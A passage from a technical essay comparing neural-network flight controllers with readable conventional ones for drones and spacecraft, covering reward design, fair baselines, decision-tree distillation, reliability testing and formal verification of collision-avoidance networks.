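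To find out where the advantage came from, Song and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to train a network to follow the minimum-time trajectory, with the same cost function as the predictive controller. Both failed in the realistic simulator, and the network followed the trajectory less accurately than the controller did, so the advantage did not come from reinforcement learning being better at optimisation.

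Next they used the same learning algorithm with a different objective, which rewarded progress towards the next gate:

r = (previous distance to gate) − (present distance to gate) − 0.01 × (rate of turn)

A drone flying straight at a gate at 30 m/s, with 100 commands a second, earns 0.3 points per command. It gains 10 points for finishing and loses 10 for a collision. The objective doesn't include a trajectory, so the network is not penalised for leaving a path that has become unwise, and it learned to pass closer to the middle of the gates. Even without training on randomised drones, it got through all the gates in the realistic simulator, while the network that had learned to follow the trajectory did not.

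This result matters for interpretability because the trajectory is the part of a conventional system that people can inspect before the flight. Song and colleagues acknowledge that engineers like separating planning from control partly for that reason, but in this race, removing that separation improved the flying. However, a readable plan is only one form of interpretability, and the experiment did not test whether a readable controller could use the gate objective directly.

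### Giving the rival the same chances

Researchers often compare learned controllers with a conventional controller taken unchanged from a drone's standard software. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, found that such comparisons tended to favour learning in three ways. First, the network was trained on the score used in the final test, while an engineer tuned the conventional controller by hand. Second, the network was trained on the task itself, while the conventional controller's gains were often tuned in a hover. Third, the network often received information about the upcoming stretch of the path, while the conventional controller lacked the terms needed to use that information.

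They corrected all three in a simulated task that involved following a looping path after a disturbance. The conventional controller was geometric, with one PD loop for position, another for orientation, and an added term for the acceleration that the path will require. An automatic search tuned its eight gains to maximise the same reward used to train the network. The network has three layers of 256 neurons and more than 130,000 weights.

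Over 1,000 trials with an ordinary quadcopter, the typical position error was 0.12 m for the network and 0.16 m for the geometric controller. Most of the difference came at the start, when the network recovered from the disturbance faster. The network then kept a small permanent error, while the geometric controller's error shrank towards zero. The network's average error is therefore lower than the geometric controller's over a short flight but higher over a long one.

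Kunapuli and colleagues conclude that the geometric controller does better on the reward itself, but their results support this only for a drone with a rigid arm attached, where it scored 13.8 out of 15 and the network scored 13.6. On the ordinary quadcopter, the network scored 14.2 and the geometric controller 13.4, so it is fairer to describe the two as about equal overall.

The faster recovery mattered most when the drone had little time to catch a ball. With two seconds to reach it, the network caught 99% of balls and the geometric controller 97%. With 1.1 seconds, the network caught all of them and the geometric controller 37%. This is a large gain over a carefully tuned controller, but the test was in simulation, and the geometric controller's structure was designed for the drone's centre of mass, not the end of an arm. A second network that was given only the centre of mass still caught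 75%, so the fixed structure of the geometric controller's two PD loops probably explains much of the difference.

### When the simulator is wrong

Most of these networks learned in a simulator, which differs from the real craft; this difference is called the simulation-to-reality gap. InnoCube's reaction wheels had unmodelled faults. Each wheel did not respond to commands for a random time of up to 20 seconds after the software switched it on. The wheels also sometimes failed to respond near zero speed, and their speed readings could jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute. On 8 December one wheel twice failed to respond to the network's commands for several seconds, and the satellite took 132 seconds to settle.

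The gap between simulation and orbit affected speed much more than accuracy. In simulation, the network completed the repeated 120° turn in an average of 37 seconds, but in orbit it needed 69. It still settled within 1° each time. Djebko and colleagues chose not to correct the simulator after launch, to test whether the network could handle the differences unaided.

The G&CNet flights went less smoothly at first. The networks ran 450 times a second and sent their commands to a quadcopter's motors with no conventional controller in between. Izzo and colleagues report that forces missing from the model made the drone dive and overshoot, and led to errors that built up until the flight became unstable. To keep the commands smooth, they trained the networks to minimise energy, or a mixture of energy and time. They still regard the mismatch between the model and the real drone as the biggest obstacle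 to aggressive manoeuvres.

They addressed the gap by measuring it during the flight. One network received the difference between predicted and measured turning forces. Another received an estimate of the motors' maximum speed, which helped it stay on the best path when the motors reached their limit. In ESA's *Drone racing prepares neural-network AI for space* (2024), Christophe De Wagter of Delft University of Technology explains that if the propellers give less thrust than expected, the accelerometers detect this and the network adjusts its commands.

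The drone flights that Izzo and colleagues describe did not include a race against a tuned conventional controller, so they show that a G&CNet can fly a real drone on a modest processor, but not that it flies better than a conventional controller. The flights were also meant to build trust before anyone planned a demonstration in space.

In simulations by Kunapuli and colleagues, an inaccurate drone model increased the error of a neural network much more than that of a readable geometric controller. They optimised both controllers for a simple drone and then tested them on a more realistic one, whose motors respond with a delay and have limits. The network's position error was 0.86 m, compared with 0.16 m for a network trained on the realistic drone. The geometric controller's error was 0.23 m, compared with 0.18 m after tuning on the realistic drone.

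In the race, the network coped with a wrong model, while trajectory tracking failed. The two results can be reconciled if what matters is how heavily a controller depends on its model. A tracker on a minimum-time trajectory depends on it heavily because it has no spare thrust to correct errors. A PD loop depends on it much less because it only reacts to the error it measures. A network may depend on its model heavily or very little, according to its training objective and the variety of drones it was trained on, and nobody can tell which by reading its weights.

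### Human champions and crewed fighters

Learned controllers have also beaten people. In June 2022, a neural network controller developed by Song and colleagues recorded faster laps than three professional drone pilots, including two international champions. The pilots had practised on the course for a week. But a motion-capture system gave the network almost exact measurements of the drone's position, and the network reacted with less delay than the pilots.

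Swift, the system in Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, removed the first of these advantages by relying on the drone's own sensors. It learned in simulation and from data recorded in real flights, and won several head-to-head races against each of three champions. In April 2025, a Delft drone with a single camera beat three former world champions in a knockout race in Abu Dhabi. Its network sent commands directly to the motors, an approach the Delft team traces to ESA's G&CNets.

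Beating a human champion doesn't show that a neural controller outperforms conventional ones. A person watching a video feed and moving two sticks reacts more slowly than a computer, so a well-designed interpretable controller might also win.

Crewed aircraft provide even less evidence about performance. In 2023 learned agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off. The US defence research agency DARPA said that they never needed to during the dogfights, but did not say who won. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing had an agent called Centaur fly a Gripen E fighter in long-range air combat exercises, with a safety pilot in the cockpit ready to take over. Neither programme has published a comparison with a conventional automatic controller. The flights show that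 engineers trusted these agents to fly while a person could intervene at once, which nobody could do for a probe years from Earth.

### Where the gain is real

Learned controllers keep two advantages over carefully tuned conventional ones. They recover faster from large disturbances, and they can race a drone closer to its limits without crashing. The faster recovery has been shown only in simulation. The racing result includes real flights, but on a single course and against predictive controllers from 2023.

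In slower and more precise work, the evidence favors conventional controllers or is missing. NASA's standard controller flew Astrobee more accurately than the network did, and the tuned geometric controller ended with a smaller error than the learned one. InnoCube's network was more accurate than a PD controller, but nobody had tuned that controller for the job. For interplanetary flight, where the promised gain is propellant, no one has yet compared a G&CNet in flight with a controller that tracks a reference trajectory. Spacecraft mostly do slow, precise work, where the case for an opaque controller is weakest. The case is stronger for a landing or a close approach to a tumbling object, where a fraction of a second may decide whether the craft survives.

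## Whether a readable controller can perform as well

Conventional controllers perform about as well as neural networks in slow, precise work, and many of them are readable. Where networks do better, it is still unclear whether a readable controller could match them. People who speak of a trade-off between performance and interpretability usually assume that it couldn't. Their claim combines a mathematical fact with an uncertain estimate of how much performance a controller loses in practice by being readable.

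### The price of readability

Let A be a class of controllers and R the readable ones among them. Write J*(A) and J*(R) for the lowest cost that any controller in each class can achieve. Every member of R is also a member of A, so

J*(R) − J*(A) ≥ 0

This difference is the performance lost by requiring the controller to be readable. It can't be negative, and in the 100 m flight it is zero because the rule that minimises time fits on one line.

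The performance lost by using a readable controller also depends on the cost function. An even simpler rule is to accelerate to 5 m/s, coast, and start braking 12.5 m from the target. The craft accelerates for 5 s, coasts for 15 s and brakes for 5 s, so it arrives after 25 s instead of 20 s. But the engine runs for only 10 s instead of 20 s, which halves the propellant. If the mission allows 25 s, no controller can use less propellant. With a top speed of v, the craft covers at most v(25 − v) metres in that time, so v must be at least 5 m/s to cover 100 m, and reaching that speed and stopping again takes at least 10 s of thrust.

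Nobody can measure the price directly, because it compares the best members of two classes. Engineers compare a readable controller that some search has found with a network that some training run has produced:

measured gap = price of readability + shortfall of the readable controller − shortfall of the network

A controller's shortfall is how far it performs below the best controller in its class. A readable controller can outperform a neural network that was trained badly. The gap can also be wide because the search for a readable controller was poor, even if the best readable controller would perform as well as the best network.

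Some of the belief in a wide performance gap comes from illustrations without data. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) criticises a chart from a DARPA research programme that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart has no units on its axes and doesn't come from an experiment. She also questions whether it is fair to compare a 1984 decision-tree method with a 2018 deep network.

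### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin's argument concerns decisions with high stakes, such as bail and parole. It has four premises.

1. An explanation of an opaque model is a second, simpler model, and it must be wrong somewhere. If it always agreed with the original, people could use it and discard the original.
2. An explanation that is sometimes wrong can't support trust. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is false, and users don't know which.
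3. An explanation can predict a model's output well and still rely on different inputs. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk of reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks it possible that COMPAS uses only inputs that are correlated with race, such as age.
4. An interpretable model is often just as accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. On data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

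She concludes that people should build interpretable models for such decisions instead of explaining opaque ones.

The first premise is true of any simple account of everything a network does, but narrow questions can still have true answers, such as how much further from the target a braking craft would have to have been to still be thrusting. The second premise leaves out other grounds for trusting a controller, such as a proof about its commands. The argument depends most on the fourth premise, because the other three show only that opaque models have a serious drawback, which engineers might have to accept.

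Rudin supports the fourth premise partly from experience. Her team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid from messy records, some dating from the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms they tried differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data and improve the predictions significantly. She concedes that some applications may need a black box but says she hasn't encountered such an application.

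### Many equally good models

Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect accurate interpretable models. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described what he called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, while each suggests that different variables matter. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) defines the Rashomon set as the models that perform almost as well as the best one. In symbols,

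Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε }

where F is a class of models, L is the error and ε is the loss of accuracy that people are willing to accept. The argument then runs as follows.

1. Data are finite and often noisy, so many models fit them almost equally well, and the Rashomon set is large.
2. A large set of models with diverse predictions probably includes some that a simpler function can approximate closely.
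3. Such a function is nearly as accurate as the model it approximates, so it probably belongs to the set too.

If all three premises hold, an accurate and simple model probably exists. Rudin infers the first premise from the fact that very different algorithms often get similar scores, and *Amazing Things* cites a proof that, in specific cases, noisy data tend to produce many good models. The second premise is only probable. The argument doesn't show how to find the simple model, which can be computationally very hard.

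### From predictions to commands

Most of this evidence comes from tabular data about people, loans or cables. Nobody can predict rearrest perfectly, for example, so many different models can perform about equally well. The solver gives a G&CNet plentiful examples with hardly any noise, so the first premise loses its main support in this case.

Control problems also have near-equal solutions because performance often changes little near the optimum. If the craft in the 100 m flight limits its top speed to v, the trip takes 100/v + v seconds. This is 20 s at 10 m/s, 20.1 s at 9 m/s and 20.5 s at 8 m/s, so lowering the top speed by 20% lengthens the trip by only 2.5%. Many controllers come within a few per cent of the optimum even without noise, and some of them may be simple.

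Unlike a wrong prediction about one defendant, however, a wrong command changes the state in which the controller gives the next one. A few errors at critical moments can ruin a flight, while many errors elsewhere do no harm. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) copied a network that landed a simulated lunar module into two simpler controllers. A decision tree chose the same action as the network in 78% of states but earned only 46% of its return, the total reward for a flight. A set of weighted sums agreed with the network in 73% of states and earned 198% of its return. The network itself probably flew poorly, since a less faithful copy did about twice as well. Either way, agreement with the network was a bad guide to how well a copy flew.

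*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) confirms that the effect occurs in sequences of decisions. Several policies were trained on the same expert's decisions, and verification showed that some of them behaved identically but differed internally. This doesn't show that any of them was readable. A readable controller may also have to fly differently from the network, so it matters more for the trade-off that controllers can behave differently and perform almost equally well.

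Many spacecraft controllers meet Rudin's condition about meaningful features because their inputs are positions, velocities and angles, but a controller that takes raw camera images doesn't.

### Copying a network into a tree

Engineers often obtain a readable controller by distillation, which means training a simpler model to copy a network's decisions. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, the best-known distillation method for decision trees. VIPER requires a trained network, called the teacher, and an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and then following the teacher. V(s) is the return from following the teacher from state s onward.

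1. The teacher flies several simulated flights, and the algorithm records each state with the teacher's action.
2. Each state receives the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a), the amount that the worst possible action would lose there.
3. The algorithm draws states from the record in proportion to their weights and fits a decision tree to them.
4. The tree flies the next flights. The algorithm records the states it reaches, labels them with the action the teacher would have taken, and adds them to the data.
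5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, it keeps the tree that performed best in tests.

The weights focus the tree's limited number of tests on the states where a wrong action does the most harm. At the start of the 100 m flight, thrusting the wrong way for one second delays the arrival by 2.1 s. At the point where the craft should begin to brake, thrusting forward for another second delays it by 11.2 s. VIPER would therefore sample the second state about five times as often as the first. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while the same procedure without weights needed 7,967.

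Bastani and colleagues also show what imperfect copying costs. If J is the cost of a flight of T steps, then

J(student) − J(teacher) = T × ℓ

where ℓ is the average of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the states the student visits and the actions it takes there. This is exact for any student. If a controller loses a thousandth of a second per command on average, a flight of 2,000 commands takes 2 s longer.

The formula measures the loss only after the student has flown. For a version of the method called Q-DAGGER, the researchers prove a bound in terms of the weighted training error ε:

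J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + Tε + a remainder that hardly grows with T

VIPER's bound holds with high probability after enough rounds of training. The bound for the older method, DAGGER, multiplies Tε by the largest loss that a single wrong action can cause, but its ε counts all errors equally. If one error can ruin the rest of the flight, the older bound grows with T², while the new one grows with T, provided that the student makes few mistakes in critical states. However, the proof assumes a kind of training that decision trees don't allow, so the bound motivates VIPER's method but doesn't guarantee how well its trees perform.

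Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, offer a different bound and a method that works from recorded flights, without having to consult the teacher again. Their bound subtracts a penalty from the student's expected performance:

penalty = γd² / (2(1 − γ)³)

Here d measures how much the two controllers' action probabilities differ in the state where they differ most, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no flight can earn more than 100 points. The penalty exceeds that maximum once d passes about 0.014, and d is 2 if the controllers choose different actions with certainty in even one state. An engineer can use the bound to guide training, but not to guarantee that a particular copy will perform well.

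Distillation may also exaggerate how much performance a controller must lose to be readable. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are smaller than DAGGER's but still don't achieve the best possible balance of size and performance. Some of the measured performance gap therefore comes from the particular tree that distillation produces, not from the requirement that the controller be readable.

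### Programs, formulas and linear rules

A programmatic policy is a short program, usually built from if-then statements. Engineers define a small language that fixes which quantities a program may test and which actions it may choose, then have a computer search for good programs. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) search by alternating between changing a program's structure and tuning its numbers, without using a neural network as a teacher. One of their programs schedules factory jobs by choosing among three traditional rules of thumb, based on two weighted sums of quantities such as the share of machines that are free. They prove that the error of the best program shrinks exponentially with its depth, but each extra level can double the number of branches that somebody has to read, which makes the result less useful.

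*BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) evolves lists of rules. It starts with 200 random lists, keeps the best quarter, recombines and alters them, and subtracts points for every condition a list contains. In the mountain car task, a car starts in a valley and loses one point per time step. One list with five rules and seven conditions scored −88.7 on this task, compared with −108.2 for a network.

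The list is more complicated than necessary, because several of its conditions test positions that the car never reaches or repeat a command that a later rule would give anyway. Apart from rare borderline cases, it amounts to a single rule: push right if the car is moving right, and otherwise push left. A reader can work this out in a few minutes, which would be much harder with a network. The comparison of scores is less reliable, because Shahnazari and colleagues report typical runs and their network had only just passed the success threshold of −110.

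Symbolic regression searches for a formula instead of a list of rules. The computer combines the state variables with operations such as addition, multiplication and absolute value, and keeps the formulas that control the flight well or match examples of good control. Such a search could find a formula like −sign(x + v|v|/2), the optimal rule for the 100 m flight. Shahnazari and colleagues cite two earlier examples, Deep Symbolic Policy and one that derived equations from recorded data.

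A linear policy is simpler still, since it multiplies each state variable by a fixed number and adds up the results. For the 100 m flight, consider the rule

u = −sign(x + 5v)

From 100 m the linear rule is perfect: it starts to brake at 50 m and arrives after 20 s. From 25 m it brakes too early and creeps towards the target, taking about 30 s to come within 10 cm, while the best possible time is 10 s. From 400 m it brakes too late and overshoots by 163 m. A linear rule can be excellent near the conditions it was tuned for and poor elsewhere. Replacing the input v with v|v|, and 5 with ½, gives a rule that is optimal everywhere but is still a weighted sum of two quantities. The choice of inputs can therefore matter more than the complexity of the controller.

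Engineers can shorten a linear policy by penalising the size of its weights, which drives some of them to zero. This method, the Lasso, minimises

average squared error + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

Yi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Interpretability and Performance in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that too small a λ leaves irrelevant variables in the policy and too large a λ removes important ones. If the 100 m rule lost its velocity term, the craft would swing back and forth past the target forever. The paper's linear method matched or outperformed the methods it was compared with, but the real-world data came from Chinese video and shopping platforms, where a bad decision doesn't endanger a craft.

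### Trees against networks

VIPER's early results were encouraging on simple tasks. A tree with a single question earned the maximum score for keeping a pole upright on a moving cart. In Pong, a tree with 127 nodes scored 20 points out of 21, and one with 769 nodes scored all 21. Bastani and colleagues also made a tree for the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. It needed 9,757 nodes, 4,878 of them questions, to score 4,014 against the network's 4,189, which made it too large to read.

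*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) compares decision trees of at most 1,024 leaves with neural networks on ten tasks. The table gives the average return and its spread for eight of them. Higher returns are better, so a negative return is better the closer it is to zero.

| Task | Numbers in the state | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 | −101 ± 10 | −102 ± 11 |
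| Pole on a cart | 4 | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
| Two-link pendulum (Acrobot) | 6 | −84 ± 25 | −86 ± 44 |
| Lunar landing, engines on or off | 8 | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
| Lunar landing, adjustable thrust | 8 | 262 ± 64 | 236 ± 96 |
| Swimming robot | 8 | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
| Walking robot | 17 | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

On the first six tasks, the tree performs about as well as the network or better. The network in the first landing task scored far below the one with adjustable thrust, and Ringer and Tokic suggest that it was overfitted, meaning too closely adapted to its training. The tree's lead on that task is due more to the weak network than to the tree. On the two running and walking tasks, the tree loses about half of the return.

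The half-cheetah results also show how much a percentage depends on the teacher. The tree from 2018 kept 96% of its network's return and the smaller tree from 2026 kept only 56%, yet the smaller tree scored higher in absolute terms. The networks had improved even more. (The versions of the simulator may also differ, so the scores are only roughly comparable.)

A tree with 1,024 leaves is still too large to read as a whole, so Ringer and Tokic pruned theirs. Their most successful method removes the branches that the controller uses least, tests the smaller tree, and restores a branch if the return has dropped too far. In the landing task with adjustable thrust, the return fell from 237 with 1,024 leaves to 138 with 116 leaves, but a tree with only 32 leaves scored 206, and a person can read its 31 questions. However, the spread for that tree was 91 points, which suggests that some landings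 went badly. Picking the best of many pruned trees also favours lucky scores.

Pruning by use is particularly dangerous in safety-critical control because it can remove branches needed for rare failures. A branch that handles a stuck thruster might be active in one flight out of ten thousand, so test flights would rarely use it, and removing it would hardly change the average return.

Kohler and colleagues made the broadest comparison, distilling networks into roughly 40,000 small trees, linear policies and smaller networks. On classic control tasks like the first three in the table, the copies almost always matched the original. On simulated robots and Atari games, they fell short on average, but these averages include many deliberately tiny models, so they don't show how well the best readable controller could do. No type of controller offered the best balance of performance and interpretability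 on every task. Small networks tended to score highest on classic control, and trees on Atari games in which the controller received object positions instead of pixels.

People can also design a readable controller by hand. In quadcopter simulations by Kunapuli and colleagues, a geometric controller of this kind performed about as well as a network. A study that compares networks only with distilled trees leaves out hand-designed controllers.

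### More dimensions and camera images

The difficulty with trees grows with the number of state variables, partly because of geometry. Each question in an ordinary tree compares one variable with a threshold, so the tree can only approximate a curved boundary with a staircase. In the 100 m problem, for approach speeds up to 10 m/s, the braking curve extends over 50 m, and a staircase that stays within 1 m of it needs 25 steps. For a probe with seven state variables, the boundary has six dimensions, and 25 steps in each would make 25⁶, or about 244 million steps. This estimate is pessimistic, because a real boundary may be nearly flat in some directions, but a tree can still become unreadable when a formula for the same boundary would be short.

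The number of variables alone doesn't reliably predict whether a readable controller can match a network. A tree did so for the swimming robot, whose state has eight variables, one more than the probe's. None of the comparisons above includes an interplanetary transfer, so it is unknown how much performance, if any, a readable controller would lose on the task G&CNets were designed for.

A decision tree can match a network on camera images and still not be readable. Qian and colleagues trained networks to play two Atari games from pixels and used part of each network to reduce the image to 16 numbers. On each game, decision trees given those numbers earned between 99% and 103% of the return of two of the three networks. The third network always chose the same action, so copying it was not a meaningful test. A typical node in one of these trees tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, but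 nobody knows what feature 13 means. A reader can follow how the tree chooses an action from the 16 numbers, but not how the network computes them from the image. The 19-neuron lane-keeping network had the same limitation.

Engineers can avoid this by separating vision from control, as Paredes-Vallés and colleagues did on their drone, so the readable controller receives quantities with a physical meaning. But engineers still can't tell how the vision network arrives at its estimates.

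## Whether a controller can be shown safe without being explained

When no readable controller performs as well as a neural network, engineers may still be able to show that the network is safe. Several philosophers think that this can be enough without an explanation. Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and he argues that people should judge medical algorithms by their tested accuracy too. Maya Krishnan argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to another goal, which they can often pursue directly. Scott Robbins argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and its consequences, not on whether a machine made it.

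For a flight controller, the argument has three premises: engineers have written down everything the craft must do and avoid, they have evidence that the network complies in all the conditions it will meet, and a safe backup can take over if it doesn't. If all three are true, nobody's safety depends on knowing why the network gave a command.

The reasoning is sound, but aspirin had advantages that a space probe's controller lacks. Millions of people had taken it, later patients resembled earlier ones, and a doctor could stop the treatment. A new controller on its way to an unvisited comet has no earlier missions to judge it by, and there may be no safe way to stop it.

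### What a failure-free record proves

If a controller fails in a fraction p of its flights, the chance that it completes n independent flights without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a controller fails on 1 in 1,000 flights, the chance of seeing no failures falls to 5% after 2,995 flights. About 3,000 failure-free flights therefore support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. In general, showing that the failure rate is below a small value p takes about 3/p flights if none fail, or about 4.7/p if one flight fails.

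A simulator can run 3,000 flights quickly, but orbital tests are scarce. InnoCube's network settled within 1° in all 13 manoeuvres of its two test series, but by the same calculation this rules out only failure rates above 21%. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a "trust gap" in which engineers don't trust autonomous systems that have had little testing, and so give them few chances to be tested.

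For airliners, authorities expect catastrophic failures of a system to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342 years for a fleet of a thousand aircraft flying day and night. If the network were retrained, the testing would have to start again. Engineers usually reach such low rates by combining independent parts that are unlikely to fail together. Spare copies of a network don't help in the same way, because identical networks make the same mistake in the same state.

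These figures are also valid only if the test conditions resemble those of real flights. If the tests leave out a type of sensor fault, engineers cannot infer how the controller will respond to it from any number of successful trials.

### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification replaces testing on samples with a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated range. It works best on networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), as their activation function.

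Suppose a craft in the 100 m problem approaches its target at 10 m/s, so that it should brake once 50 m or less remain. A network with two ReLU neurons can approximate the best command at this speed:

u = −1 + max(0, d − 49) − max(0, d − 51)

where d is the distance left in metres. The command is full braking up to 49 m and full thrust from 51 m, with a ramp in between. An engineer wants to prove that the network never thrusts towards the target when d is 50 or less. Tests could try only some of the infinitely many distances, but the proof needs just two cases. The second neuron outputs zero throughout, because d − 51 is negative. If d is at most 49, the first neuron also outputs zero, and u = −1. If d is between 49 and 50, then u = d − 50, which is never positive.

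If training had left the two thresholds at 48 and 50, the second case would give u = d − 49. The proof would fail with a counterexample, such as 49.5 m, where the network would thrust at half power. The engineer could run the network at 49.5 m to confirm the fault.

The same idea extends to larger networks. Once we fix which neurons are on and which are off, the network reduces to linear formulas, which computers handle well. But n neurons have 2ⁿ possible on-off combinations, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

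The algorithm avoids checking most combinations of on and off neurons. It searches for an input that breaks the property. At first it lets a neuron's output disagree with its input, then it repairs these disagreements one at a time. It considers the on and off cases separately only for neurons it has repaired five times. Doing this for about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest. If no input can satisfy all the conditions at once, the property holds.

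### The collision-avoidance networks

Doshi-Velez and Kim chose aircraft collision avoidance as their example of a system that people can trust without an explanation. Katz and colleagues tested their method on an early neural network prototype of one such system, ACAS Xu, which advises an uncrewed aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that it is clear of conflict. Its designers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, large enough to be a concern on certified aircraft hardware. Forty-five networks with 300 ReLU neurons each could replace the table and together take up less than 3 MB.

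The table below covers some of the properties that Katz and colleagues checked. For each property, it gives the number of networks for which they proved it, refuted it or ran out of time.

| Property | Proved | Refuted | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never rated the worst advice | 1 | 35 | 0 |
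| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (first version) | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, second version | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| With a large vertical separation after a weak left turn, the advice is "clear of conflict" or weak left again | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The 35 refutations in the second row turned out to come from a mistake in the requirement rather than a fault in the networks. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers later accepted this behaviour. The refutation in the last row was a real discrepancy from the lookup table, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining.

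For speed, the program that produced the proofs used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues monitored and corrected for the rounding errors, but they acknowledge that this doesn't fully guarantee the results.

### From one command to a whole encounter

A more serious limitation is that each proof concerns a single piece of advice. None of them shows that the aircraft stay apart, which depends on how the aircraft move and what the networks advise a second later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the whole system keeps the aircraft apart. They assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They defined a collision as two aircraft coming within 152 m of each other horizontally at the same height, and their method works backwards from these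 collisions.

1. They divide all possible collisions into 1.27 million small groups, according to the aircraft's relative position, headings and speeds, the previous advice, and whether the aircraft are level or closing vertically.
2. For each group, they calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They round these earlier states to a grid and run the networks on every grid point, keeping only the points where the networks would have given the advice that leads to the collision.
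4. They repeat this until no earlier states remain or until the aircraft are more than 18.5 km apart, where the system is not yet active. In the second case, they have found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

They found such paths in less than a minute. The original networks, without any rounding, also produced collisions from the same starting points. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's way when the networks turned it back into the intruder's path, causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened.

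Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's own speed to 305–366 m/s, they proved the rounded version safe by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The original networks had a collision at 294 m/s. The proof covers only the rounded version, which engineers could fly by adding the rounding step on board. The network would then behave like a large lookup table and control the aircraft slightly less well.

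The same study shows how much random testing can miss. Bak and Tran simulated a hundred batches of random encounters, each with 1.5 million encounters, the number that engineers had earlier used to evaluate the system. The batches contained 17 collisions on average when the aircraft were at the same height, but only 0.07 when they were closing vertically, so at least 93 of the hundred batches in the vertical case contained none.

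A team with one of those clean batches could have correctly claimed a failure rate below 2 in a million for encounters drawn in the same random way. But a low average rate doesn't show that the controller is safe for an operator whose aircraft often fly in the dangerous conditions. In all 150 million simulations with vertical closing, no colliding aircraft was flying faster than 105 m/s, but the backward search found a collision at 294 m/s.

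Verification also helped Bak and Tran find what they consider a strong candidate for the root cause. In one collision, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before impact, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180° to +180°. Both angles describe the same direction, but a network receives them as opposite extremes.

### How large a system engineers can verify

The time the backward search takes depends mainly on the number of state variables. The number of neurons hardly matters, because the search only has to run the network. After rounding, the aircraft problem has five state variables: two for relative position, one for heading and two for speed. A drone model that ESA researchers use for racing has 16. Even ten steps per variable, which is far too coarse for a race, would give 10¹⁶ states, and a computer that evaluated the network a billion times a second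 would need 116 days to check one command in each state.

Methods that split ReLU neurons into cases depend more on the network, and they don't apply directly to InnoCube's controller, which uses a smooth activation function, or to recent G&CNets, which use sine activations. Other tools can approximate smooth functions, but the approximation errors add up over a long flight. Hobbs and colleagues concluded in 2026 that formal verification of neural controllers is still limited to small state spaces and short time horizons, and is impractical for complex spacecraft control. A network of a few thousand weights can therefore be small enough to run on a modest flight processor but too hard to verify over a whole mission.

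### Certifying a landing network

ESA's researchers have aimed for a more modest result, a probability that a spacecraft near its planned trajectory will meet a requirement. *Certifying Guidance & Control Networks* (Origer, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) uses a landing on the asteroid Psyche as an example. The spacecraft's initial mass can be up to 5% above or below the planned value, and in at least 95% of cases it must be moving at no more than 15 m/s when it reaches an altitude of 1 km.

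The method first simulates the planned landing with the network in control. From this one flight, it derives a polynomial that gives the state at a later time for any small change in the starting conditions. The requirement applies at an altitude of 1 km, which a heavier spacecraft reaches at a different time. The method therefore solves for the crossing time and substitutes it back, which gives a polynomial for the velocity at 1 km. From that polynomial and the range of possible masses, it calculates the average velocity and its spread.

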